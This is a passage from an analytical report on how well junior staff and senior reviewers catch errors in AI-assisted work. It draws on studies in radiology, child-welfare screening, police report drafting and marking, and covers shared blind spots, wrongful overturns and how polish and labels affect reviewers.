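If the department knew only its two averages, 60 and 50 per cent, the number of escaped errors could be anywhere from 10 to 50. No more than 50 can escape, because the reviewer would miss only 50 of the AI's 100 mistakes. At least 10 must escape, because the 60 mistakes the junior accepts and the 50 the reviewer would miss add up to 10 more than the total. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies these bounds to pairs of language models that judge the same claims. If two models have error rates of 10 and 5 per cent, both accept the same false claim 0.5 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, but up to 5 per cent of the time when they aren't.

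### Overlap in real checks

Littlewood and colleagues tried their model on data from computer science students who had searched two simulated railway-signalling programs, each seeded with eight faults, either by reading the code or by running tests. On one program, the code readers missed 44.0 per cent of the faults on average. Multiplying that rate by itself gives an estimate of 19.4 per cent still undetected after a second, separate reading. The researchers' estimate was 25.3 per cent, because they allowed for some faults being harder to find than others.

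A reading followed by a round of testing would leave 17.9 per cent of the faults undetected, compared with the 21.7 per cent predicted by multiplying the two methods' average miss rates. The two methods tended to miss different faults. One fault got past 15 per cent of the readers and 94 per cent of the testers, while another got past 81 per cent of the readers and 28 per cent of the testers. The result is fragile because each program had only eight faults, and on the other program the covariance between the miss rates was slightly positive. But it shows that the covariance can be negative, in which case a second check removes more errors than multiplication predicts.

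A senior who reads a junior's draft is usually repeating the same kind of check, so the two tend to miss many of the same errors. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, adding a second radiologist raised average sensitivity from 63.9 to 68.6 per cent. If the two had missed cancers independently, it would have risen to about 87 per cent. Some of the cancers both radiologists missed may have been invisible on the image, which is the extreme form of a case that is hard for both readers.

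A second opinion can still be useful when its errors overlap with those of the first. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, ran 48 AI-written versions of one program on a million test inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures were traced to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification. Taking a majority vote among groups of three versions still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

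In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used ten existing datasets, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews, to simulate a workflow in which a second person decides only when the first person and the AI disagree. The second person had not seen the AI's answer. When the AI was right, the second person sided with it 71 per cent of the time. When the AI was wrong, they rejected its answer only 47 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance, since each question had two possible answers. The first person had got these cases right, so they can't have been impossible for people. Many of the participants were not experts, and a senior dermatologist would presumably do better. But a reviewer's general accuracy is a poor guide to how many of the AI's errors they will catch, because people and the AI find many of the same cases hard.

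### Correct work that the reviewer spoils

Reviewers also change answers that were right. Assume that the junior in the invented department follows all of the AI's right advice and reaches the correct answer whenever they reject wrong advice. The reviewer then receives 940 correct answers and 60 wrong ones. If the reviewer wrongly overturns 2 per cent of the correct answers, that adds about 19 errors. The reviewer also corrects 21 errors, so checking all 1,000 cases reduces the total only from 60 to about 58.

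Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gives the general condition for a second pass to do more good than harm. In the terms used here, it is

catch rate > (correct items ÷ wrong items) × wrongful overturn rate

For the department, the ratio is 940 to 60, or about 15.7, so the reviewer must catch more than 15.7 × 2 per cent, or 31 per cent, of errors for review to remove more than it adds. The reviewer's real catch rate, 35 per cent, is only slightly higher. At the 50 per cent catch rate from the test, the department would have expected review to remove a net 11 errors.

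Reitich points out that the ratio of correct to incorrect items is 3 when 75 per cent of the submitted work is correct and 19 when 95 per cent is. At 95 per cent, even a reviewer who catches and fixes every error does net harm if they spoil more than one in 19 correct items. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes the same base-rate effect in language models that revise their own answers.

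Reitich's own measurements also come from language models. When Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems again after seeing another model's worked solutions, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy dropped from 84 to 67 per cent. Human reviewers may do far less damage, but their net effect is also the number of errors they correct minus the number of right answers they spoil.

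The department's comparison of 21 against 19 gives all errors equal weight. If the reviewer mostly catches missed fractures, and the wrongful overturns are mostly false alarms that a follow-up scan clears up, review may still be well worth doing. The comparison is also based on the generous assumption that the junior follows all correct advice. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues used, people whose first answer conflicted with correct AI advice switched to it only 34 per cent of the time. If the junior wrongly rejected 5 per cent of the AI's correct advice, another 45 errors would reach the reviewer. The escaped-error formula omits these because it covers only mistakes that begin with the AI. With them included, the catch rate needed to break even would fall to 17 per cent.

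A department cannot learn its catch rate by comparing overall accuracy before and after review. A fall from 60 errors to 58 could mean 21 corrections and 19 wrongful overturns, or two corrections and no overturns. Reitich illustrates this with a published test in which GPT-4 revised its own answers to 200 maths problems and went from 191 right to 183. The model may have corrected none of its nine wrong answers or all nine. To measure the catch rate, someone has to record the answer to each case before and after the check and find out which was right.

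### Which change helps most

The hypothetical department can try to lower the junior's acceptance rate, raise the reviewer's catch rate, reduce the overlap between their failures, or reduce wrongful overturns. A 10-point change to both kinds of error is comparable to a 20-point change to one kind, because each moves the average by the same amount.

| Change | Errors reaching reviewer | Escaped errors | Wrongful overturns | Final total |
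|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 39 | 19 | 58 |
| Acceptance 10 points lower on all errors | 50 | 34 | 19 | 53 |
| Miss rate 10 points lower on all errors | 60 | 33 | 19 | 52 |
| Acceptance 20 points lower on subtle errors only | 50 | 31 | 19 | 50 |
| Miss rate 20 points lower on subtle errors only | 60 | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| Miss rate 20 points lower on obvious errors only | 60 | 36 | 19 | 55 |
| No overlap, same average rates | 60 | 30 | 19 | 49 |
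| Wrongful overturns halved | 60 | 39 | 9 | 48 |

The benefit depends mainly on which errors people get better at catching, and little on whether the junior or the reviewer improves. Training the reviewer to catch every obvious error prevents three errors from escaping, while the same average improvement on subtle errors prevents nine, as many as removing the overlap altogether. Halving the wrongful overturns helps about as much, and may be easier than teaching anyone to catch errors they now miss.

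In the lower-acceptance row where the junior gets better across the board, 50 errors reach the reviewer and 53 remain after the review, so the department would be better off without it. The reviewer is no worse than before, but has fewer errors to correct and slightly more correct work to spoil. Juniors who rely less on bad advice therefore need reviewers who are slower to change their work, or the review will undo part of the improvement.

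Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, similarly concluded that improving a computer aid helps more on difficult cases than on easy ones. They used illustrative figures for a radiologist who reads mammograms with an aid and misses 18.9 per cent of cancers. If the aid fails a tenth as often on easy cases, which are nine tenths of the total, the figure falls only to 18.7 per cent, because the radiologist needed little help with those. The same improvement on the remaining, difficult cases lowers it to 17.1 per cent.

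For the same reason, a better AI can help less than its lower error rate suggests. If the tool in the invented department stopped making obvious errors, its error rate would halve, from 10 to 5 per cent, but escaped errors would fall only from 39 to 36, because people were already catching most of the obvious ones.

Reducing overlap is the hardest of these changes to make, because it takes a reviewer who catches the errors the junior tends to miss. A reviewer who missed 20 per cent of subtle errors and 80 per cent of obvious ones would still miss half on average, but would let only 21 errors escape. Few people complement a junior in this way, but a different kind of check can, as testing did for the railway programs. In the hiring-test notebooks, a reviewer who read the code line by line might well have missed the leak, while one who began by asking where the "left" label came from would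 probably have found it.

A reviewer must be accurate as well as have different blind spots from the junior. One who missed 65 per cent of both subtle and obvious errors would have no overlap with the junior but would still let 39 errors through. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and it rose slightly under another way of reading the models' judgements. Different blind spots can also outweigh lower accuracy. In the simulations in *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a group that included a machine could beat a group of people even though the machine was less accurate than they were, when the people's errors were highly correlated with each other but not with the machine's.

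All of these calculations change one rate and hold the others fixed, but real reviewers adjust. Factory inspectors find a smaller share of the defects at each successive reinspection, a pattern that *The Two-Inspector Problem* (1986) calls the fault rate effect. In Lijo's model in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reviewer weighs time spent checking against the harm from mistakes. As the AI becomes more accurate, the reviewer checks less, and just as many errors get through as before, until the AI is so accurate that checking is no longer worth the time.

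## What expert reviewers catch and miss

The reviewer in the invented department caught 35 per cent of the errors that reached them. To find the real figure for a hospital or a law firm, researchers would have to give juniors some wrong AI advice, record who accepted it, pass the resulting work to expert reviewers, and compare the reviewers' decisions with the correct answers. No published experiment seems to include all of these steps. The evidence below is therefore indirect, because each study lacks at least one of juniors, expert reviewers, AI or a count of the errors.

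Research on other kinds of oversight has similar gaps. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a paper on developers who supervise AI agents, describes most of the field as either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Of the 140 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 31 raised concerns about patient safety. A few also suggested that clinicians who delegate more work to a system may become worse at noticing its errors, but none tested this systematically as the work happened.

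### Juniors, AI and seniors in one trial

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, came closest to studying the full chain from AI draft to junior's edit to senior review. Their trial covered 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals and tested Janus-Pro-CXR, which drafts chest X-ray reports. The researchers randomly assigned residents to work with or without the system. For each patient, one resident with one to three years' experience edited the system's draft while another wrote a report without it. Senior radiologists then reviewed, revised and issued the reports, as they do in ordinary practice.

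In the trial, expert radiologists rated the quality of the residents' reports on a five-point scale, giving the AI-assisted reports an average of 4.36 and the others 4.12. The AI-assisted reports also scored higher for agreement with a reference report (4.30 against 4.14), and at least three of the five experts preferred them for 54.3 per cent of patients. Residents with AI took 121 seconds per report, and those without took 148.

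Bai and colleagues did not count how many of the AI's errors the residents accepted, or how many of those the seniors corrected. The agreement score cannot replace these counts. As in the Cleveland fracture study, the reference was the report the senior had issued, so an error that the resident accepted and the senior missed would have raised the score.

Residents with AI diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4 per cent of patients, and residents without it in 36.1 per cent of the same patients, a difference of about 48 people. Bai and colleagues suggest that the AI gave residents the confidence to turn a "possible" finding into a definite one. Some of the extra diagnoses may have been real pneumonias that the unaided residents overlooked, and others may have resulted from over-reliance. It would help to know how many of them the seniors struck out, but that count is missing.

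The researchers also expect clearer drafts to need fewer changes from seniors. But seniors would also make fewer changes if they trusted a well-written draft too easily. A future trial could separate these explanations with few additions to the workflow, which already produces the AI's draft, the junior's version and the senior's version. The researchers would need to keep all three and have independent experts establish what each X-ray showed.

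### Second readings of mammograms

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) counted corrections in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, but the first reader was either a radiologist working alone or the AI itself, so nobody in their experiment consulted an AI tool and then submitted work to a senior.

The study used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Tissue tests confirmed the cancers, and two years of normal follow-up confirmed the healthy cases. Five radiologists and a commercial AI system each drew boxes around suspicious areas. Four other radiologists then read all 220 cases with a first reader's boxes in view, and could keep, remove or add boxes. For each second reader, a random half of the cases came with the AI's boxes and the rest with a radiologist's. For a separately chosen random half, the second reader also learned whether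 the first reader was the AI or a person. The AI's boxes looked the same as the radiologists'. With two breasts per woman and four second readers, this made 1,760 paired readings.

| First reader's result | Readings | Second reader reversed it | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 20 | 38.5% |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | 193 | 49.0% |
| Marked a cancer correctly | 316 | 13 | 4.1% |
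| Cleared a healthy breast correctly | 998 | 55 | 5.5% |

The second readers corrected 213 of 446 errors (48 per cent) and wrongly overturned 68 of 1,314 correct readings, so total errors fell from 446 to 301. Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The second readers found 20 cancers that the first reader had missed but dismissed 13 that the first reader had marked, so the number of missed cancers fell only from 52 to 45.

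These rates are approximate. Based on the counts, first readers were right 74.7 per cent of the time, but based on the separate scores of the AI and the radiologists, an even mix of the two should have been right about 79 per cent of the time. The second readers were also not senior to the first. They had 3 to 18 years of experience, while the first readers had 1 to 25, so the experiment is closer to review by a colleague than by an attending.

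#### Why the AI's errors were easier to overturn

The abstract reports that the AI as first reader had a sensitivity of 85.2 per cent, a specificity of 79.5 per cent and an accuracy of 80.8 per cent. According to the detailed results, those are the final figures after a second reader had checked the AI's work, and the AI did worse on its own.

| First reader | Measure | First reader alone | After the second reader |
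|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Sensitivity | 83.6% | 85.2% |
| AI | Specificity | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| AI | Accuracy | 74.0% | 80.8% |
| Radiologist | Sensitivity | 84.3% | 90.7% |
| Radiologist | Specificity | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| Radiologist | Accuracy | 84.5% | 85.0% |

Second readers reduced errors far more when the first reading came from the AI (from 26 to about 19 per hundred readings) than when it came from a radiologist (from 15.5 to 15). The final result was still less accurate with the AI because it had made so many more errors at the start. The researchers estimate that in ordinary screening, where about six women in a thousand have cancer, an AI first reading would lead to 208 recalls per thousand women, compared with 168 after a radiologist's. They had set the AI's threshold for marking an area only to match the radiologists' sensitivity, so a stricter threshold might have reduced the false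 alarms.

When Sossavi and colleagues compared first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were 2.14 times as high if the first reading came from the AI. They attribute this to well-founded scepticism. Before the experiment, each second reader had seen a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and common failures.

The AI's errors may also have been easier to see. Second readers removed 63 per cent of its false marks on benign macrocalcifications, which are coarse deposits of calcium, and 46 per cent of those on finer deposits. They removed only 21 per cent of its false marks on benign masses, which look more like tumours. The statistical model accounts for whether the first reader was wrong but not for how convincing the error was, so it treats marking an obviously harmless deposit the same as marking a shadow that fooled another radiologist. Radiologists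 also tend to make the same mistakes as each other, which is the overlap described in the last section. Pairs of radiologists agreed in 92.8 per cent of readings, while the AI and a radiologist agreed in 80.3 per cent.

The AI had marked all 13 of the dismissed cancers. The second readers never removed a radiologist's correct mark. If they had kept those 13, sensitivity after an AI first reading would have been roughly 92 per cent, slightly higher than after a radiologist's. Most of these cancers were small masses or faint asymmetries, with a median size of 11 millimetres. Distrust of the AI could explain the dismissals, though less easily the six in which the second reader did not know whether the AI or a radiologist had made the mark. In those cases, the reader may have guessed that it was the AI's, or may have stopped taking the marks seriously after a run of false alarms on the same images.

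#### What disclosure changed

Second readers corrected an error in 19.1 per cent of cases (84 of 440) when they knew who had read first, and in 13.6 per cent (60 of 440) when they didn't, counting each woman once per second reader. These figures are much lower than the catch rates in the table because they are shares of all cases, including those in which the first reader made no error.

There were 880 such readings, so the denominator of 440 covers the whole disclosed half, including the cases in which a radiologist had read first. The comparison therefore seems to show the effect of knowing whether the first reader was AI or a radiologist, although the abstract presents it as the effect of knowing that the first reader was AI. Disclosure also helped in the researchers' other analyses. With the correctness of the first reading held constant, it raised the odds of a correct final decision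 by 58 per cent. It had no visible effect on the number of cancers dismissed, which was seven with disclosure and six without.

An attending who reviews a resident's AI-assisted report would face a different mix of errors from either group in this experiment. The resident has presumably removed some of the AI's more obvious false alarms, which second readers caught most often, and the remaining errors appear under a colleague's name. Sossavi and colleagues also warn that a set with so many cancers may make readers unusually vigilant. For both reasons, 48 per cent probably overestimates what the same radiologists would catch in a three-party workflow.

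### Clerical errors and conceptual ones

Whether a reviewer notices an error depends a good deal on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,784 people recruited online, each of whom checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves but presented them as an AI's extractions from tables in company reports. Participants saw the original table, the suggested figure and the rules for a valid answer, for instance that it must cover the whole company and be in tonnes. Only the last seven figures counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong.

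| Suggested figure | People who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| Wrong, with a misspelt number | 82% |
| Wrong, taken from another year or category in the table | about 77% |
| Wrong, because it broke the rules of definition | 31% |
| Right, but only someone with specialist knowledge could tell | 21% |

People can find a mistyped number by comparing it with the table. To find the definition error, they had to understand what the number was supposed to represent, and most did not manage this even with the rules on the same screen. The last row shows a correct figure that nearly four in five people rejected. It came from a BlackBerry table that reported emissions from purchased electricity in two ways, one based on the local grid and the other on the company's energy contracts. People apparently rejected the figure because they did not know which method applied.

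People spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on right ones, so most of them can't have paused for long over something that looked odd. Among the 1,200 or so who had answered a survey on AI a week earlier, those who were more sceptical of AI let fewer errors through. They also rejected more of the correct figures, but were more accurate overall. People were not noticeably more careful after seeing three wrong suggestions at the start of the task, or when offered a bonus for being in the most accurate tenth.

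Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. This group rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was about the same as the other half's. A senior reviewer who must rewrite whatever they reject has a similar reason to accept a doubtful passage.

None of these people were experts, and an accountant who specialises in emissions would surely recognise the BlackBerry figure. There were also only four errors among the figures that counted, so the result for each kind of error comes from roughly one table. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how many errors a professional reviewer would catch, but better evidence of which kinds are harder to spot. The mammogram readers showed a similar pattern, as they were better at removing marks they could recognise as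 harmless at a glance than marks that took careful judgement.

### What attendings corrected before AI

Radiologists have long recorded how often attendings disagree with residents, which gives a baseline for review without AI. *Interpretation discrepancies of abdominal imaging by on-call radiology residents* (Yang, Lim and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,132 cases from a Korean hospital between 2016 and 2019. Residents had interpreted the scans during nights and weekends, and attendings completed the final reports within one or two days.

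The final interpretation differed from the resident's in 64 cases, or 5.6 per cent. In 30 of these (2.6 per cent of the total), the resident was wrong about something potentially life-threatening, such as active bleeding or a blocked bowel. The overall rate is low partly because many scans showed nothing life-threatening. Among the 359 patients whose scans did, residents got 8.4 per cent wrong. They missed or misread 10 of 52 bowel obstructions, in six cases mistaking them for a bowel that had merely stopped moving.

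Second-year residents had the highest discrepancy rate, at 8.3 per cent, compared with 5.3 per cent for first-years and 3.4 per cent for third-years. First-years could ask a senior resident for help and did so in 77 of their 187 cases, so some of their errors had probably been corrected before an attending saw the report.

In 23 of the 30 serious discrepancies, the resident had missed something on the scan. A report that says "no active bleeding" reads the same whether or not it is true, so an attending could discover the bleeding only by opening the images. A reviewer who saw only the report might catch a contradiction or an implausible diagnosis, but would have had almost no chance of catching these 23 errors.

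The figures are not catch rates, however, because nobody knows how many errors the attendings left uncorrected. Yang and colleagues reduced this problem by also using operations, tissue tests and later treatment to establish the final interpretation, but they would still have missed any error that neither the attending nor the patient's later care exposed. These missing errors may distort the recorded mix of errors as well as their number. An attending who looks again at the scan can easily correct an oversight, but may share the resident's mistaken reasoning about what a visible abnormality means. Oversights could therefore dominate the list partly because attendings catch them more easily.

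Reviewers also caught some errors too late to prevent delays in treatment. Of the 64 patients whose interpretations changed, 33 had surgery or another procedure later than they should have. For on-call decisions made at night, the relevant catch rate is the share of errors that the reviewer corrects before someone acts on them.

### Supervisors at a child-abuse hotline

Supervisors at child-welfare agencies were reviewing algorithm-assisted decisions well before language models became common. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using a risk score to help staff decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. According to Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), call screeners had previously gathered information for supervisors, who made the decision. Under the new policy, screeners saw the score and made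 a recommendation, which supervisors approved or changed. Junior staff therefore began using the algorithm at the same time as their supervisors became reviewers.

The system scored the predicted risk that a child would enter foster care from 1 to 20. If the score was 18 or more, it labelled the report a mandatory investigation, and a screener could reject the label only with a supervisor's approval. This rule discouraged screeners from ignoring the tool but did nothing to stop them from following a wrong label.

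A technical fault then created something close to an experiment. The software often entered zeros for parts of a family's history, so some families received the wrong score. Screeners didn't know about the fault, but they could look up the correct information in the county's records. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) took 11,802 reports where staff had a free choice and compared the scores screeners saw with those that correct data would have produced.

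Staff investigated 66 per cent of the reports labelled mandatory, and 57 per cent of those wrongly given that label. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. Visits to the families supported these choices, as caseworkers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families in that range.

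This is encouraging, but it does not show how often supervisors catch errors, because the figures describe only the final decision, and either a screener or a supervisor could have rejected a wrong label. Staff also may not have noticed that a score was wrong, since an alarming phone call would have prompted an investigation regardless of the score. The corrected score is also only a prediction, so a family with a corrected score of 16 may well have needed a visit, in which case following the wrong label did no harm.

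Later figures confirm that staff often departed from the tool. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff agreed with 61 per cent of the tool's automatic recommendations to investigate between December 2016 and November 2018. Under a later version, the software selected a default decision for both high-risk and low-risk reports, and the county's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) notes that supervisors regularly override these defaults. A high override rate rules out blind deference, but many of the overrides could still be wrong.

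De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether the staff had resisted wrong scores because they had learned the job before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova studied this question with data from the same county in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022). They compared senior screeners, who had handled at least 300 reports before the tool was introduced and at least 300 after, with juniors who had started later. The juniors' decisions followed the scores more closely, but the researchers found no evidence that the seniors compensated better for wrong scores. The seniors investigated more families at every level of risk, which looks like independence from the tool but doesn't show that they could tell when it had failed.

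Supervisors can also take part in the decision from the start. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial with 4,681 reports in a Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers, led by at least one supervisor, discuss each report. For a random set of families, the team could consult a risk score. Children in those families later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the teams opened investigations at the same overall rate. The teams did not simply follow the score. Discussion notes suggest that it drew their attention to details it did not include, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances.

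Supervisors led the teams for both groups of families, so the trial measured the value of adding a score, not the value of supervision. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score also did better than the algorithm would have alone. These supervisors saw the evidence at the same time as their staff, rather than approving a finished recommendation, so their success is weak support for having a senior sign off afterwards.

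### Expertise, error type and the raw evidence

Reviewers probably need to be much more experienced than the juniors they check. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the 2023 mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, moderately experienced readers were right 81.3 per cent of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 24.8 per cent when it was wrong. The second figure was only five points above the beginners' and about twenty below that of the most experienced readers. The readers in the experiment saw the AI's suggestions themselves, which only some reviewers do. Still, the result is a warning for departments where a third-year resident checks a first-year's work and the attending only glances at it.

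Seniority does not make up for a lack of skill at the particular judgement. Chen and colleagues found that trained tutors who had AI advice did no better than the AI alone. The law students in Worledge and colleagues' experiment were complete beginners, but with the assistant they were generally more accurate than the assistant alone. They had a better tool than the tutors, and they could also check its advice against the court file, whereas the tutors had no document they could use to check whether a piece of praise was effective.

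Access to the raw evidence matters most for errors of omission. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it was a key reason the hotline staff coped with the faulty scores. They also mention the staff's training in reading the original records and the time they had to do so. Handling a call and writing it up took 25 to 35 minutes on average, far longer than a radiologist spends on a chest X-ray. Access alone was not enough for the people checking emissions figures, who missed most of the conceptual errors despite having the table and the rules.

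The hotline tool displayed a number without listing the facts behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that such a list might have exposed the fault, because a screener would have seen a zero where the records showed several earlier reports. But the list might also have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to open the records. Similarly, a resident's draft report could help an attending notice the faint line on the wrist X-ray, or it could make it easy to sign "no fracture" without studying the image.

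## What the reviewer is told about the AI's part

A resident's draft that reads "no fracture" contains the conclusion but hardly anything about how the resident reached it. The attending doesn't see what the resident asked the AI tool, what it returned, what the resident thought before seeing the output, or what the resident checked afterwards. These gaps are small with a fracture-detection tool, since the resident could describe the whole exchange in a sentence. They are much larger when a junior has spent an hour with a language model and hands over three pages of finished prose.

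### What the finished work leaves out

In police work, the record of what the AI wrote can be lost. Axon's Draft One writes a first draft of a police report from an officer's body-camera recording. According to EFF, a digital-rights group, the officer signs a statement that they have reviewed and edited the draft, copies the text into the report and closes the window, and the draft then disappears. A sergeant therefore cannot compare the draft with the report to see which sentences the officer changed.

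The officer doesn't see everything either. In RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast episode on these tools, the criminologist Ian Adams lists three things that go into such a report: the transcript or notes, the vendor's instructions to the model, and the model itself. Vendors keep their instructions secret as intellectual property, so an officer could not give the sergeant the full prompt. Adams also expects officers to remember less about an AI draft they reviewed than about a report they wrote. If so, the junior may not be able to fill in much when a reviewer asks about gaps.

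Sometimes the junior formed no view before seeing the AI's advice, so has none to pass on to the reviewer. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), people tested generative AI systems for problems and reported what they found. When an AI tool offered to draft the reports, they submitted 150 of 160 unchanged. The median report in that version of the system was 52 words long, compared with 16 without AI help, so the reports looked more thorough. One participant admitted, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

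*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) found a similar habit among security analysts, who investigate possible attacks on computer systems. They closed 108 cases with an AI assistant that drafted the closing report. In the median case, 96.7 per cent of the draft remained in the final version. The analysts mostly accepted a draft whole or discarded it and started again, even when parts were sound.

Submitting an AI draft unedited is not in itself over-reliance, because an analyst who has checked a correct draft has no reason to edit it. But an analyst who pasted the same draft unread would submit an identical report, so a reviewer would need a record of what the analyst checked to tell the two cases apart.

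### Polish and missing warning signs

Vague sentences and empty sections used to help reviewers because they often showed where a junior's knowledge had run out, and seniors learned to look there first. A language model smooths those sentences and fills those sections whether or not the junior understands the matter any better.

In emergency relief, for example, *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) compared AI-written situation reports, the regular updates that agencies issue during a disaster, with professional ones. On Cyclone Idai, drafts written from a list of expected topics covered those topics about as fully as the professional reports did. But for Idai and for hurricanes Irma and Maria, only 5 to 11 per cent of the official figures published on the same day exactly matched figures in the drafts. The drafts also stated their date and issuing organisation less often. Neither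 result is precise, because exact matching would miss rounded figures and an AI model judged the coverage. Even so, the paper's advice that reviewers check a draft's "figures, dates, and sources, not its headings" is sensible.

Atlassian, which sells workplace software, ran an experiment on how polish affects reviewers. It asked 903 office workers to evaluate a colleague's proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two basic flaws. It planned a self-help website but included no way to get staff to use it, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by the number of requests. Some people read a rough version and others read a version that AI had polished. Those who read the polished version were 22 per cent less likely to flag the first flaw and 15 per cent less likely to flag the second.

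In Atlassian's study, people spent 62 per cent more time reviewing the polished version and read it 31 per cent more slowly, which fits poorly with the company's conclusion that polish makes reviewers less vigilant. Perhaps the polished business language was harder to read. Atlassian also reports only relative changes, not the share of people who found each flaw, and it used a language model to classify their written answers. The company is a vendor offering to fix the problem it studied, so someone else needs to repeat the study.

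Managers found the flaws about as often whether or not the proposal was polished, but entry-level employees found far fewer when it was. If this result holds, it is good news for senior review, but one short proposal about help-desk requests is a weak test of how well a senior lawyer or radiologist would do.

A third group saw the polished version with "Status: Early Draft" at the top and a request for feedback. The share who regarded it as highly finalised fell from 37 to 21 per cent, and people were as willing to criticise it as they were the rough version. Because the label and the request appeared together, either could have caused these changes. A junior can't easily do the same with work submitted for final approval, since it is no longer an early draft.

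### Police supervisors who could not tell

Police1, a trade publication, tells police supervisors that being prepared to recognise AI writing is now a core requirement of the job. Adams and colleagues (2026) tested whether experienced supervisors can do so without help. They recruited 92 supervisors, all sergeants or above, who had been responsible for approving reports for an average of 21.8 years. The supervisors completed 354 evaluations of 80 police reports from an earlier randomised trial of Draft One. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group that opposes the technology, puts the number of AI-assisted reports at 20.

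Supervisors guessed which reports involved AI no better than chance, but they still rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy. Adams estimates a drop from roughly the 50th to the 36th percentile. Overall quality ratings did not differ reliably, and supervisors approved about 22 per cent of the reports in each group.

The supervisors' approval rate of 22 per cent matches earlier estimates of how often supervisors approve a report at the first attempt. They would have sent back nearly four reports in five, so they were not approving reports automatically. Draft One works only from the transcript, so its draft lacks anything the officer saw but nobody said aloud, such as a suspect sweating or looking around. The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, but did not send them back more often than the others.

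Adams and colleagues regard the result as a failure of oversight, while the ACLU takes the ratings as proof that AI text does not fool experienced police managers. For anyone who depends on review, the first reading is better, because a low rating does not stop a report if the reviewer then approves it.

The evidence for both halves of the finding is modest. If the evaluations were spread evenly, about 88 concerned AI-assisted reports, and about 19 of those ended in approval. A sample this small could miss a difference of ten percentage points in the true approval rates. The accuracy result has a p-value of 0.038, but accuracy was one of six dimensions. If the six ratings were independent and there were no real differences, at least one would still fall below 0.05 about a quarter of the time. All six ratings were less favorable to the AI-assisted reports, which is some reassurance, but supervisors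 who dislike a report tend to mark it down on everything. The accuracy ratings also record supervisors' impressions rather than the number of errors they found, so the experiment does not show what share of errors they catch.

Supervisors with two decades of practice could not tell which reports came from the AI tool Draft One, so a sergeant who needs to know has to learn it from the officer or the software. California now requires such reports to disclose the use of AI, as Adams mentions in the RTI International episode, but the law does not require disclosure of the vendor's hidden instructions.

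### The same work credited to AI or to a person

Researchers have also tested how reviewers respond to being told where work came from, by changing only the label on identical work.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise that had been wrongly marked 5 out of 10. In the harsh version the student had four of five answers right and deserved 8, and in the lenient version the student had one right and deserved 2. A list beside the exercise showed which answers were right, so the teachers only had to count them. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

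| Version | Deserved mark | Suggested mark | Average distance from deserved mark, colleague label | Average distance, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 8 | 5 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Lenient | 2 | 5 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

A teacher who kept the 5 would be 3 points from the right answer. With the harsh mark, the AI label left teachers further from the right answer. The raw difference is 0.20 points, or about 14 per cent, and adjusting for the teachers' characteristics raises it to 0.30 points, the 22 per cent that Goulas and colleagues report. With the lenient mark, the label made no significant difference, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one with the harsh mark.

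Anchoring on the 5 probably caused more error than the "AI" label. Teachers who thought they were correcting a colleague were still off by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average, although the task only required counting to five. Teaching experience made no significant difference to the label's effect. The effect was clearest among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but this pattern is tentative because some of these groups' estimates overlap with those of the other teachers.

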